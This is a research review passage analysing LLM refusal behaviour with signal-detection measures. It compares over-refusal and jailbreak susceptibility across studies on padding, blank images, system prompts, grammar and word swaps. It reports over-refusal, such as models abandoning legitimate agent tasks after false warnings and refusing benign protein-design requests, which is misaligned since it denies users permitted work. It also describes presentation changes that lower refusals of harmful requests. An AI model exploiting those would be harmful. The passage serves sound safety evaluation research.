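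When padding follows the request, researchers would have to trace the harm signal to the position where the reply begins. If the padding moves only the threshold, harmful and harmless requests should shift by the same amount along the refusal direction. If the harm signal fades on the way, harmful requests should move towards the harmless ones, which should stay almost where they are. Llama 3.1 8B would suit this experiment because padding removes most of its refusals and there is only weak evidence that it has a separate harm signal.

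## Whether harmful and harmless requests shift together

The three views of why refusal rates change make different predictions about harmful and harmless requests. If an edit moves only the threshold for refusing, the refusal rates for both should rise or fall together, and d′, which measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, should stay the same. If the edit disrupts the whole model, d′ should fall and the two rates should move closer together. On the learned-cue view, the result depends on the cue. A cue that works on any request, such as an apology at the start of the reply, moves both rates the same way, but a cue tied to particular words or topics may move only one.

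The answer also affects whether to expect a model that refuses too many harmless requests to be harder to jailbreak.

### Three possible links between over-refusal and jailbreaks

Over-refusal and jailbreak susceptibility may trade off against each other. Models with the same d′ lie on one curve, and a lower criterion moves a model along it towards refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless. An over-refusing model would then be harder to jailbreak, because a harmful request would have to look much less harmful before the model answered it.

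Over-refusal and vulnerability to jailbreaks may instead share a cause. A model with a low d′ does not reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it refuses some harmless requests and answers some harmful ones. Over-refusal would then be a sign that the model is easier to jailbreak.

A model's over-refusal rate may also be unrelated to its jailbreak susceptibility. For example, a model might refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words, but comply with harmful ones when a jailbreak works through the answer format.

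Suppose a jailbreak reduces the evidence of harm in every harmful request by one standard deviation. The table applies this to three imaginary models to show how far the first two links diverge.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests refused after the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2.56, c = 0 | 10% | 90% | 61% |
| Lower criterion (d′ = 2.56, c = −0.5) | 22% | 96% | 78% |
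| Lower discriminability (d′ = 1.56, c = 0) | 22% | 78% | 41% |

The last two models over-refuse equally often, but one resists the jailbreak better than the first model and the other worse. If the jailbreak instead bypassed the decision about harm, all three might comply equally often, and there would be no link.

### System prompts around fixed requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with its own priority: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, treating quoted text as data, offering safe help, and transforming a text without following it. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one stated when it applied, and the most detailed one added what to do in uncertain cases. Each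 level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

Gupta and Tanwisuth sent ten open models 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. They sent three commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. They calculated d′ and c for each of the 312 combinations of model, family and clarity, and used partial η² to measure how much each factor mattered. Partial η² is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

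| Factor | Partial η² for the criterion | Partial η² for discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity | .188 | .014 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on both the criterion and discriminability (d′). The prompt family affected the criterion much more than discriminability, and prompt clarity had no statistically significant effect on discriminability. The average criterion was 0.302 with prompts from the Refuse family and 0.553 with those from the Answer family, and it was lower with Refuse prompts in all 13 models. At the average d′ of about 2.37, that difference corresponds to refusing 81% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the most detailed ones, while d′ stayed between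 2.35 and 2.41.

Prompt families had some effect on discriminability, with an average d′ of 2.46 for Answer prompts and 2.25 for Evidence prompts. This gap of 0.21 moves each refusal rate by only about 0.1 standard deviations, in opposite directions, whereas the gap of 0.25 in the criterion, c, moves both by 0.25 standard deviations in the same direction.

The analysis also detects only effects that all models share. If a prompt raised d′ in one model and lowered it in another, the two changes would cancel out and count as unexplained variation. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that the direction of these differences varied across models. The small partial η² for discriminability therefore means that no family of prompts reliably makes models better or worse at separating the requests, though an individual model's d′ may still change.

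The result does not depend on the small samples for the commercial models. With the ten open models alone, partial η² for prompt family was .360 for the criterion and .063 for discriminability. With all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the values were .215 and .060. But the commercial models' d′ values, such as 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are very uncertain because only eight of those 28 requests were unsafe.

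Some of the shift in the criterion may arise because the study counted only outright refusals. A model therefore appeared more permissive if it responded to a harmful request with a question or a safe alternative. Clarifying questions made up 47.4% of responses with Clarify prompts and 32.3% with the others. The counting method matters less for the comparison between Refuse and Answer prompts, since neither mainly asks for clarification.

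The formulas for d′ and c also assume that the evidence of harm varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.5 times as large among harmful requests, and the two averages are 3 harmless-group standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold from 2 of those standard deviations above the harmless average to 1 would then reduce the calculated d′ from 2.67 to 2.33, even though the model's ability to distinguish the two groups would be unchanged. A small change in d′ alongside a large change in c is therefore weak evidence that discriminability has changed.

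The main limitation is that system prompts contain instructions and padding does not, so these results may not apply to padding.

### A blank image and a passage of filler

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to requests that never mention an image. They tested 17 open models that accept both images and text. Five of the models ran with their reasoning mode both off and on, which made 22 settings. Each setting received 1,319 harmless but alarming-sounding requests and 655 harmful ones from OR-Bench.

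The blank image clearly shifted the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, making models refuse more in ten and less in seven. In 14 settings, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction. d′ did not clearly change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three.

The team also ran each request without an image, placing a neutral passage repeated 37 times in front of it. This directly tests how padding affects both kinds of request. The table gives refusal rates for five of the settings.

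| Model | Harmless: request alone | Harmless: blank image | Harmless: filler text | Harmful: request alone | Harmful: blank image | Harmful: filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 29.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 96.8% | 86.3% |
| GLM-4.6V Flash, reasoning on | 12.9% | 2.4% | 24.0% | 77.1% | 60.7% | 85.4% |
| MiMo-VL 7B, reasoning off | 43.6% | 20.2% | 16.3% | 93.9% | 69.6% | 81.8% |
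| Pixtral 12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 48.2% | 23.8% | 51.9% |

Filler moved the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the same direction in 18 of the 22 settings and in opposite directions in three. In the remaining setting, the rate for harmful requests did not change. Many of these changes are too small to mean much. But in all 14 settings where filler changed the rate for harmless requests by at least five points, the rate for harmful requests moved in the same direction, though by less than a point in two of them. Models refused more with filler in 14 of the 22 settings and less in eight, and d′ fell by only 0.08 on average.

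These results are the best evidence so far for a moving threshold. They count against disruption as a general explanation, since the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests did not usually move closer together. But neither explanation fully fits some models. With filler, Gemma's criterion fell by 0.87 and its d′ fell by 0.57, so it refused more requests of both kinds and also distinguished between them less well.

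The blank image halved Pixtral's refusals of harmful requests and left its refusals of harmless ones almost unchanged, which lowered d′ by 0.75. A moving threshold does not describe this change, even though Pixtral is one of the 17 settings with a clear shift in the criterion (c). A change in only one of the two rates always alters both c and d′, so a clear change in c does not by itself show that the two rates moved together. The count of 14 settings is therefore better evidence of a joint shift than the count of 17.

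Length explains little of the image's effect. A single photograph, or a set of 20 different ones, usually had about the same effect as the blank image. Filler text with as many tokens as the image did not reproduce its effect in 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. In GLM, the image and the filler had opposite effects. The presence of an image seems to act as a cue, and models may have learned different responses to it in training. If an image does act as a cue, the learned-cue and threshold views are compatible, because a cue can move the threshold. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models became stricter and others looser.

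The study also placed the blank image after the request, where it cannot affect how the model processes the request itself. The criterion still shifted clearly in 14 of 19 such settings. In three of the five models that the team examined internally, the signal for refusal had moved in the same direction as the refusal rate before the reply began. The team then took the average change the image made to Qwen3-VL 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt and added it to the activations for requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random change of the same size produced 39. All 100 requests were harmless, because the model already refused nearly every harmful one. The experiment therefore shows that the image acts on the final decision, but it does not show that the image affects harmful and harmless requests equally.

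In Jordan's main experiment, starting the conversation with a harmless factual question reduced compliance with the later request in all nine models, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points. But all the later requests were of one type, so the drop could reflect a greater tendency to refuse any request (a lower criterion) or a poorer ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (a lower d′).

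### Correlations across models

A comparison across models helped make the trade-off a common assumption. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into 80,000 harmless ones that models might still refuse. They tested 32 models on the hardest of these and on about 600 harmful prompts. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both sets). GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern over time. Its refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell from 57.4% in the March 2023 version to 12.7% in the January 2024 version, but the later version refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

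The way Cui and colleagues built the test may have strengthened the correlation. Three language models voted on whether each prompt was safe, and a check against expert labels found that this panel labeled 16% of harmful prompts as safe. For the hard set, the researchers then kept only prompts that several leading models had refused, which would tend to select harmful prompts that the panel had missed. A cautious model would rightly refuse those prompts, but the test would count those refusals as over-refusal.

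Newer models still show a similar pattern on these prompts. Across the 22 settings in Zhang and colleagues' study, refusal rates on the harmful and harmless sets have a rank correlation of about 0.80 when the prompts include no image or filler. Some models appear twice, so the settings are not fully independent.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of more than 7.1 million replies from 21 open models on four test sets, seems to contradict this. It found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032) and concluded that essentially nothing about a model's vulnerability can be inferred from how often it over-refuses. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for example, refused 0.26% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B had low rates of both, at 0.80% and 0.16%.

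The figure depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model for Hindi and English, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts, far more than any other model, and also gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published OR-Bench results is about −0.38, which suggests a trade-off but is uncertain because there are so few models. Using the models' ranks, as Cui and colleagues did, gives a correlation of about −0.32 even with Airavata included.

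The two studies also measured different outcomes. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model that corrects a harmful premise or answers harmlessly has not refused, but the audit counts its response as safe. Such models weaken the correlation in the audit but not in OR-Bench. Measurement error would also weaken the audit's correlation, and its two judge models disagreed considerably about unsafe answers. The judges' estimates of harmful compliance correlated at 0.356, compared with 0.990 for over-refusal.

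Al Hasan and Biswas's results for different groups of people illustrate how one model can make both errors for unrelated reasons. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, while Airavata's harmful compliance was highest, at 9.0%, for prompts about mental disability. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training covers some groups much more thoroughly than others. A model trained on such data could refuse too much on one topic and too little on another, so no single threshold would describe its behavior.

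### What a correlation across models leaves open

A correlation across models, whether strong or weak, doesn't show what an edit does within one model. Models differ in training data, size and developers' policies, among other things, and adding filler to a prompt changes none of these. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the main difference between models was in average d′, which ranged from 0.98 to 4.08, but changing the system prompt had little consistent effect on it within a model.

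Over-refusal and harmful compliance can also be nearly uncorrelated across models even if every model trades one off perfectly against the other. A difference in criterion between models raises one error and lowers the other, while a difference in d′ raises or lowers both. If models differ in both criterion and d′, these effects can cancel out in the correlation.

A strong correlation between refusals of harmful and harmless requests does not predict what an edit will do. Zhang and colleagues' settings ranked similarly on both kinds of request before the team attached an image, which made some settings stricter and others looser.

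### Safety prompts and defences within one model

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers to four models. All four refused more harmful and more harmless requests, as did the open models in Zheng and colleagues' study of safety prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 points from 62% on harmful prompts, and by about 55 points from 12.7% on hard harmless ones. Its d′ stayed at roughly 1.4 while its criterion fell from about 0.4 to −1.2, so almost all of the change was a shift in the threshold. Mistral Large did better, refusing about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and 10 points more of the harmless ones.

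Most of the jailbreak defences that Cui and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also made the models refuse more harmless requests. According to *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), the size of this effect depends on both the model and the defence.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, sorted defences by whether they raise refusals of all requests or widen the gap in refusals between harmful and harmless ones. They asked LLaVA 1.5, an open model that accepts images, whether it would refuse each request, and compared the probabilities with and without each defence. Safety reminders and additional safety training raised refusals of both kinds of request, while rewriting the request before the model answered widened the gap.

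The model's actual replies support this division only in part. On one of the test sets, the 13-billion-parameter version resisted 30% of harmful requests and answered 96% of harmless ones. After safety fine-tuning, these figures were 49% and 88%, but d′ stayed at about 1.2, so the model had only become more reluctant to answer. But rewriting requests to spell out the user's intention gave 26% and 97%, also a d′ of about 1.2, so in actual replies this method did not help that model separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Inserting random text into the request, which resembles padding more than the other defences do, changed neither figure by more than two points.

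### Cues that cause both errors

If the shared-cause link holds, the same weakness makes a model refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. This pattern is most likely in models that rely on surface cues. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models trained to detect attacks refused far fewer harmless prompts when the researchers removed only the words associated with attacks. When a prompt contained several harmless questions, models with this kind of training also answered far fewer of them from the second question onwards, while the models they were trained from kept answering. Both findings concern harmless prompts, so they don't show whether the same weakness also makes models comply with harmful requests.

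A study of agents provides some evidence for the other half. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) found that false warnings in the material an agent reads can make it abandon legitimate work. Three models did so in 10% to 28% of 51 tasks, and in 41% to 86% when the system prompt urged caution. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 9.8% to 86.3%. Without a warning, the model completed 96% of the same tasks, with or without the cautious prompt. We would expect this pattern if a warning brings a task close to the refusal threshold and the cautious prompt then lowers the threshold.

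On seven tasks with a genuine reason to stop, DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped every time when the reason was written as an explicit warning, and never when the same reason was stated as plain facts. A model that reacts to warning language this way will stop when it shouldn't and carry on when it should stop. But seven tasks is a very small sample, and the difference disappeared when Xiao repeated the comparison on tasks about publishing documents.

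### Whether over-refusing models are harder to jailbreak

Most of these studies, including OR-Bench and the 2026 audit, measured compliance with harmful requests as written, not after a jailbreak. The audit nonetheless describes its result in terms of vulnerability to attack. A model that refuses almost every plain request might still comply readily when someone changes the prompt.

*Strong but Brittle* (2025) compares over-refusal with the success of an attack and finds that the two rose together almost perfectly (r = 0.97), as the shared-cause link predicts. But the correlation comes from only nine points, three categories for each of three models. The attack also deliberately exploited over-refusal, so the result may be weak evidence about other attacks.

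In Zhang and colleagues' data, adding a blank image turned many refusals of harmful requests into compliance. How often a model refused harmless requests beforehand did not determine whether this happened. Settings that became looser with the image had refused 3.6% to 50.8% of harmless requests without it, and those that became stricter had refused 3.5% to 63.5%. MiMo-VL with reasoning off refused 43.6% of harmless requests and Pixtral only 3.6%, yet the image reduced refusals of harmful requests by about 24 percentage points in both. MiMo still refused more harmful requests than Pixtral afterwards (69.6% against 23.8%), as the trade-off predicts, but its greater tendency to refuse did not prevent the drop.

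Some current models refuse so often that ordinary requests cannot reveal a trade-off. Weidener and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 protein-design requests under five versions of the prompt. Under every version, it refused all of the borderline requests and between 83.3% and 100% of the benign ones. Refusals of borderline requests could not rise alongside refusals of benign ones, so the results don't show whether the model had a lower threshold for refusing or was worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

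## Whether refusal follows harm when wording is held constant

Harmful requests usually contain alarming words, and everyday requests usually don't. A model that refused every request containing a word like "bomb" or "steal" would therefore refuse most harmful requests and few ordinary ones. It would have a high d′ without having learned much about harm, and its results on most benchmarks would not distinguish it from a model that bases its refusals on what the user wants to do.

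XSTest includes safe questions that sound alarming, but it lacks a set of harmful requests in plain language, because most of its unsafe questions sound alarming too. A factorial design includes both harmful and harmless requests, each in alarming and plain wording. The effect of harm is then the difference in refusal rate between harmful and harmless requests, averaged over the two kinds of wording. The effect of wording is the difference in refusal rate between alarming and plain requests, averaged over harmful and harmless ones.

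### Harm and trigger words

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. Kwon fixed the list of trigger words and the harm labels before seeing any results, and used 120 existing prompts for each of the four combinations of wording and harm. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase, and a probe gave each prompt a harm score between 0 and 1.

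| Requests | Source | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless but alarming | XSTest | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless and plain | Alpaca | 8% | 0.04 |

Averaged as described above, harm raised the refusal rate by about 67 percentage points and alarming wording raised it by about 26. Wording made a difference only for harmless requests, because Qwen refused every harmful request with or without trigger words.

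Kwon therefore repeated the comparison with SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words, 59% of those without, and 12% of the harmless but alarming ones. Kwon calls the seven-point effect of trigger words small but real, though with 120 prompts per cell its standard error is about six points, so it could easily be chance. The gap between 59% and 12% is more informative, because a model that refused on keywords alone would refuse the alarming harmless requests and answer the harmful ones without trigger words. SmolLM2 did roughly the reverse.

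Kwon warns that the gap between 59% and 8% is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because the two kinds of harmless request come from different datasets. Some of the gap may come from other features of XSTest's questions. Kwon argues that the conclusion that refusal mainly follows harm rests on the two AdvBench cells, which share a source. But both cells contain harmful requests, so comparing them can show only that trigger words matter little when the request is harmful. The evidence that harm itself matters comes from comparing AdvBench with XSTest and Alpaca, which also mixes datasets.

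The AdvBench cells also contain different prompts rather than versions of the same prompts with words removed. A request with no word from Kwon's list may still sound alarming in some other way. Kwon's regression coefficients (5.12 for harm and 2.20 for wording) don't resolve the question either. When a model refuses every harmful request, an ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for the effect of harm, so the reported coefficient depends on how the regression was set up.

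### The same request in another form

A stricter test keeps the request the same and changes only its phrasing. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and their 100 harmless counterparts, all phrased as commands. They then had a language model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions.

Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands and 25 of the harmless ones. In the other grammatical forms, it refused between 76 and 98 of the harmful requests (86 on average) and between 8 and 30 of the harmless ones (15 on average). The lowest count for harmful requests, 76, was still far above the highest for harmless ones, 30. Whether a request was harmful therefore affected refusal much more than its grammar did, but grammar still changed the outcome for many individual requests.

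A rough estimate of d′ from these counts, with the usual correction, is about 3.2 for commands and between 1.9 and 2.6 for the other forms. Gemma's refusals therefore separated harmful from harmless requests best when the requests were commands, which is the form the benchmark uses. The figure for commands is imprecise because Gemma refused every harmful one. Klerings and colleagues also counted a harmful request as answered only if WildGuard labelled the reply both compliant and harmful, so some replies counted as refusals may have been harmless answers.

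To test whether grammar causes refusals, the team strengthened an internal feature that responds to commands. Gemma then refused every harmful request that it had answered in another form, and between 49% and 66% of the harmless requests that it had answered. Strengthening random features made it refuse only 18% of those harmful requests. The team found no evidence that phrasing an everyday request as a command makes Gemma refuse it. Gemma seems to refuse only when there is some sign of harm, and a weaker sign is enough when the request is phrased as a command.

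The effect also appears in larger models. The team tested 16 models with up to 70 billion parameters and measured the share of harmful requests that each model answered at least once in ten attempts. In every model, the least favourable form raised this share compared with commands, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The measure is deliberately severe, since it combines the worst form with the worst of ten replies.

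Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm in every form, because a probe trained on commands was about as accurate on the other forms. But its accuracy was only about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it could miss a moderate change in what the models recognise.

Grammar also complicates Kwon's comparison, because AdvBench consists of commands and XSTest of questions. This difference may explain part of the gap between harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones. It probably does not explain the whole gap, since Alpaca also consists mostly of instructions and Qwen refused only 8% of those.

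### One word at a time

A single word can affect refusal as much as grammar can. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They took requests that the models had answered and added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

It is debatable whether such an addition leaves the request unchanged. In a separate conversation, Qwen 3.5 4B could often identify the word that did not belong, and even in those cases its refusals rose by 19 to 33 points. But when the team added alarming words to harmless requests, 98.6% of the refusals treated the word as part of the request. The model may have misread the request, in which case its refusal followed the harm it saw there.

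Replacing a word avoids most of this problem. The team took harmless OR-Bench requests that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that has no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most two points. The unimportant-word control matters because the models would have answered some of the refused requests on a second attempt anyway. The team used language models rather than people to check that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

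The effect also extends to harmful requests, so part of what looks like caution about harm is a reaction to vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations control for the words in their prompts. This is not always possible, because for about a quarter of the harmful requests they examined, there was no synonym without a harmful association. Researchers cannot make the wording of those requests harmless without changing the request itself.

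### Whether framing changes the purpose

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that refusal mainly follows harm. Kanke asked four models to deflect 80 claims with a fallacy: changing the subject, pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, or attacking the speaker. Each model received every claim in 15 prompts, grouped into seven framings, and answered each prompt five times. Refusal rates for individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%, while changing the framing moved GPT-5.5's refusal rate from 0% to 100%. Kanke concludes that refusal depends on surface features of the request rather than the content of the claim.

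The claims, however, do not differ in harm. Kanke sorted them into four levels of 20 claims each: true, widely accepted, contested and false. One true claim is that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and one false claim is that the Sun orbits the Earth. Deflecting either does about equally little damage, so a model that judged harm perfectly would also refuse at similar rates across the levels. The average refusal rates were 27.1%, 24.7%, 23.2% and 25.5%, respectively. These rates show that truth and controversy have little influence on refusal in this task, but they are not evidence about the effect of harm.

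The framings, by contrast, often change what the user intends to do with the answer. The table shows refusal rates only for the two models that refused regularly, since DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused at most 1.1% of requests in any framing.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Same, for a political campaign | 85.2% | 100% |
| Same, to help students recognise manipulation | 0.6% | 0% |
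| Same, with a stated wish to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Lets the model choose one of three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Asks for a deflection without naming a fallacy | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| Same, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

Someone worried about harm would respond differently to a request to teach students to spot a trick than to a request to use it on an opponent. GPT-5.5's swing of almost 100 points between these two framings could therefore reflect close attention to harm. Kanke acknowledges that the framings change the role, the output format and the naming of a target along with the stated intent.

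The 11-point spread between claims and the nearly 100-point spread between framings are also not directly comparable, because the first is an average over all four models and the second comes from one. Averaged over all four, refusal rates range from about 0% to 46% across framings. Two of the models almost never refused, so the spread between claims for the other two must have been about 22 points, twice the published figure. Their spread between framings is about 92 points. Whether measured over all four models or only those two, framing mattered about four times as much as the claim, rather than the nine times suggested by the published figures.

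Three of the framings state no purpose, and these are better evidence that form matters. Claude refused 37.6% of requests that named a fallacy, 0.8% of those that let it choose the fallacy, and 67.5% of those that named none. It usually refused to attack the speaker when asked directly, but favoured that fallacy when it could choose. In 75.5% of its replies to the framing that offered a choice, it added disclaimers that undercut the argument, so the result may have been less harmful than a plain attack. Even so, it is hard to see why offering a choice should make the same kind of answer acceptable.

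### Topic, operation and detail

A request can touch on a dangerous topic without asking for anything dangerous. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tried to separate topic from harm in agents. They gave each agent the address of a web page, a tool to fetch it, and a harmful task to complete using the page. They measured admission, meaning how often the model called the tool.

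The experiment used 147 requests derived from HarmBench, each divided into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (explain how to produce it) and a specific detail (step by step). GPT-4o then replaced the topic or the operation with a neutral phrase, or removed the detail, in every combination, giving eight versions of each request. The table shows average admission across seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

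| Original parts kept | Admission |
|---|---|
| None | 86.3% |
| Topic | 84.8% |
| Detail | 83.3% |
| Topic and detail | 81.6% |
| Operation | 74.0% |
| Operation and detail | 70.6% |
| Topic and operation | 66.3% |
| All three | 48.8% |

Average admission is 84.0% over the four versions without the operation and 64.9% over the four with it, so the operation's effect is about 19 points. Calculated the same way, the effect is about 8 points for the topic and about 7 for the detail.

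The effect of each part depended on the others, which these averages don't show. The harmful topic lowered admission by only about 2 points when the operation was neutral, but by about 15 when the operation was harmful. Adding the specific detail lowered it by 17.5 points when both other parts were present and by about 3 otherwise. If the three parts had acted independently, the full request would have been admitted about 70% of the time, not 48.8%. We would expect this pattern if the models respond to harm, because the harm usually lies in the combination of parts such as a drug's name and the phrase "explain how to produce", neither of which is dangerous alone.

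The effect of neutralising the operation varied widely between models. It raised admission by 40.1 points in Llama 3.2 3B but by only 2.6 in Mistral Nemo, which called the tool for almost every version. It lowered admission by 6.1 points in Mistral 7B, although that model rarely called the tool even when all three parts were neutral. In three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the operation had an effect of 22.8 to 51.0 points, again larger than that of the topic or the detail.

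Another control also suggests that topic alone matters little. Nawal and colleagues kept the page about the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational, such as checking facts. Six of the seven models then called the tool at least 99.7% of the time, but the seventh, Mistral 7B, did so 33.4% of the time.

However, the study measures whether models call a tool. That decision is related to refusal, but the study's percentages are not refusal rates. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. Mistral 7B made few calls, but when it didn't call the tool, it often gave a harmful answer from memory.

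The design also did not hold wording constant. Replacing an operation changes the words along with the meaning, and Nawal and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the two. They also found that a simple classifier using only short sequences of characters could distinguish the harmful requests that the models had let through from fully neutral ones almost perfectly. Models could in principle have relied on the same superficial differences.

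Jordan reports a similar contrast for current commercial models. The study started with 324 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send. For 265 of them, a language model produced a suitable rewrite requesting an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of these rewrites on all four attempts. If rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have been answered on all four attempts, based on the models' earlier refusal rates.

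None of these requests came from the clearly harmful part of Jordan's collection, so the result is mainly about over-refusal. Jordan also did not test paraphrases that still asked for the usable content, and some of the refusals might have disappeared with any rewording. But in the other studies, single-word and grammatical changes had much smaller effects on refusals of harmless requests, so the models more likely reacted to the content they were asked to provide. That content is a reasonable guide to harm, since instructions usually enable more damage than explanations do.

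### Degrees of harm

If refusal follows harm, it should also rise as requests become more harmful. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote requests on ten sensitive topics at four levels, from clearly safe to likely harmful, and took a fifth level from AdvBench. Each of the 300 requests had two paraphrases, and four models answered every version. Gondil mainly wanted to find out whether models can predict their own refusals, and the paper's d′ values measure that ability, not discriminability.

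Gondil gives observed refusal rates for only two neighbouring levels. The models refused 0.3% of borderline requests and 57% of likely harmful ones. This is a steep rise, but the more harmful requests may also contain more alarming words, as in ordinary benchmarks.

The paper also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and infers that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. But most of this gap comes from the study's design. Each request had three versions with one reply each, so its refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

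The share of requests that received the same decision in all three versions is more informative. It was 87% to 89% for the two Claude models and 75% for GPT-5.2. Each version received only one reply, so some of the differences in decisions may be due to random variation between replies rather than wording.

Some models hardly respond to degrees of harm. Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo 3 7B requests whose harm lay in the user's intent, at four rising levels of severity. The model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them, where 17% would correspond to one refusal in six requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused nine of ten harmful requests. These samples are too small to show how either model's refusal rate changes with severity, but the gap between the two models is large.

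### What "tracks harm" can mean

Let R(h, w) be the probability that a model refuses a request with harm h and presentation w, where w covers wording, grammar, layout, length and padding. The claim that refusal tracks harm can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

In the weakest sense, refusal tracks harm if R, averaged over presentations, is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Gemma 2 2B meets this standard across grammatical forms, and SmolLM2 appears to meet it across plain and alarming wording. A keyword filter would also meet it if the average included only typical requests, so the standard is useful only for sets with enough harmful requests in plain language and enough harmless requests that sound alarming.

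If refusal also tracks small differences in harm, a model should refuse more often when a request becomes slightly more harmful but its wording stays the same, at least for requests that it neither always refuses nor always answers. The agent study and Jordan's rewrites suggest that this happens, since changing what the user would receive had a large effect while the topic stayed the same. But the wording also changed, and neither study measured how harmful each version was. Nawal and colleagues suggest using human-written pairs of requests that differ as little as possible. Independent ratings of the harm in each pair would strengthen the test.

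The strictest meaning is that R(h, w) = R(h, w′) for any two presentations w and w′ of the same request. Every model that Klerings and colleagues tested failed this standard when the grammar changed, and every model that Zhang and colleagues tested failed it when one word changed. Invariance alone also doesn't show that refusal follows harm, because a model that refuses everything is invariant.

Experiments with padding and formatting test only this last standard. If filler changes a model's refusal rate, R depends on something other than harm, but the model may still refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones. How much this failure matters depends on who chooses the presentation. Ordinary users phrase requests without thinking about refusal, so they see something close to the model's average behaviour. Someone who wants a harmful answer can try many presentations and needs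 only one to work, so jailbreak susceptibility depends on the lowest value of R rather than its average.

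## How much of the shift survives sampling noise and judging errors

A measured refusal rate can change even if the edit did nothing, and a sceptic would say many of the reported shifts arose this way. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Judges also disagree, as the two in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit did about harmful compliance. Test sets are small too. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. The same calculation applies to refusal rates.

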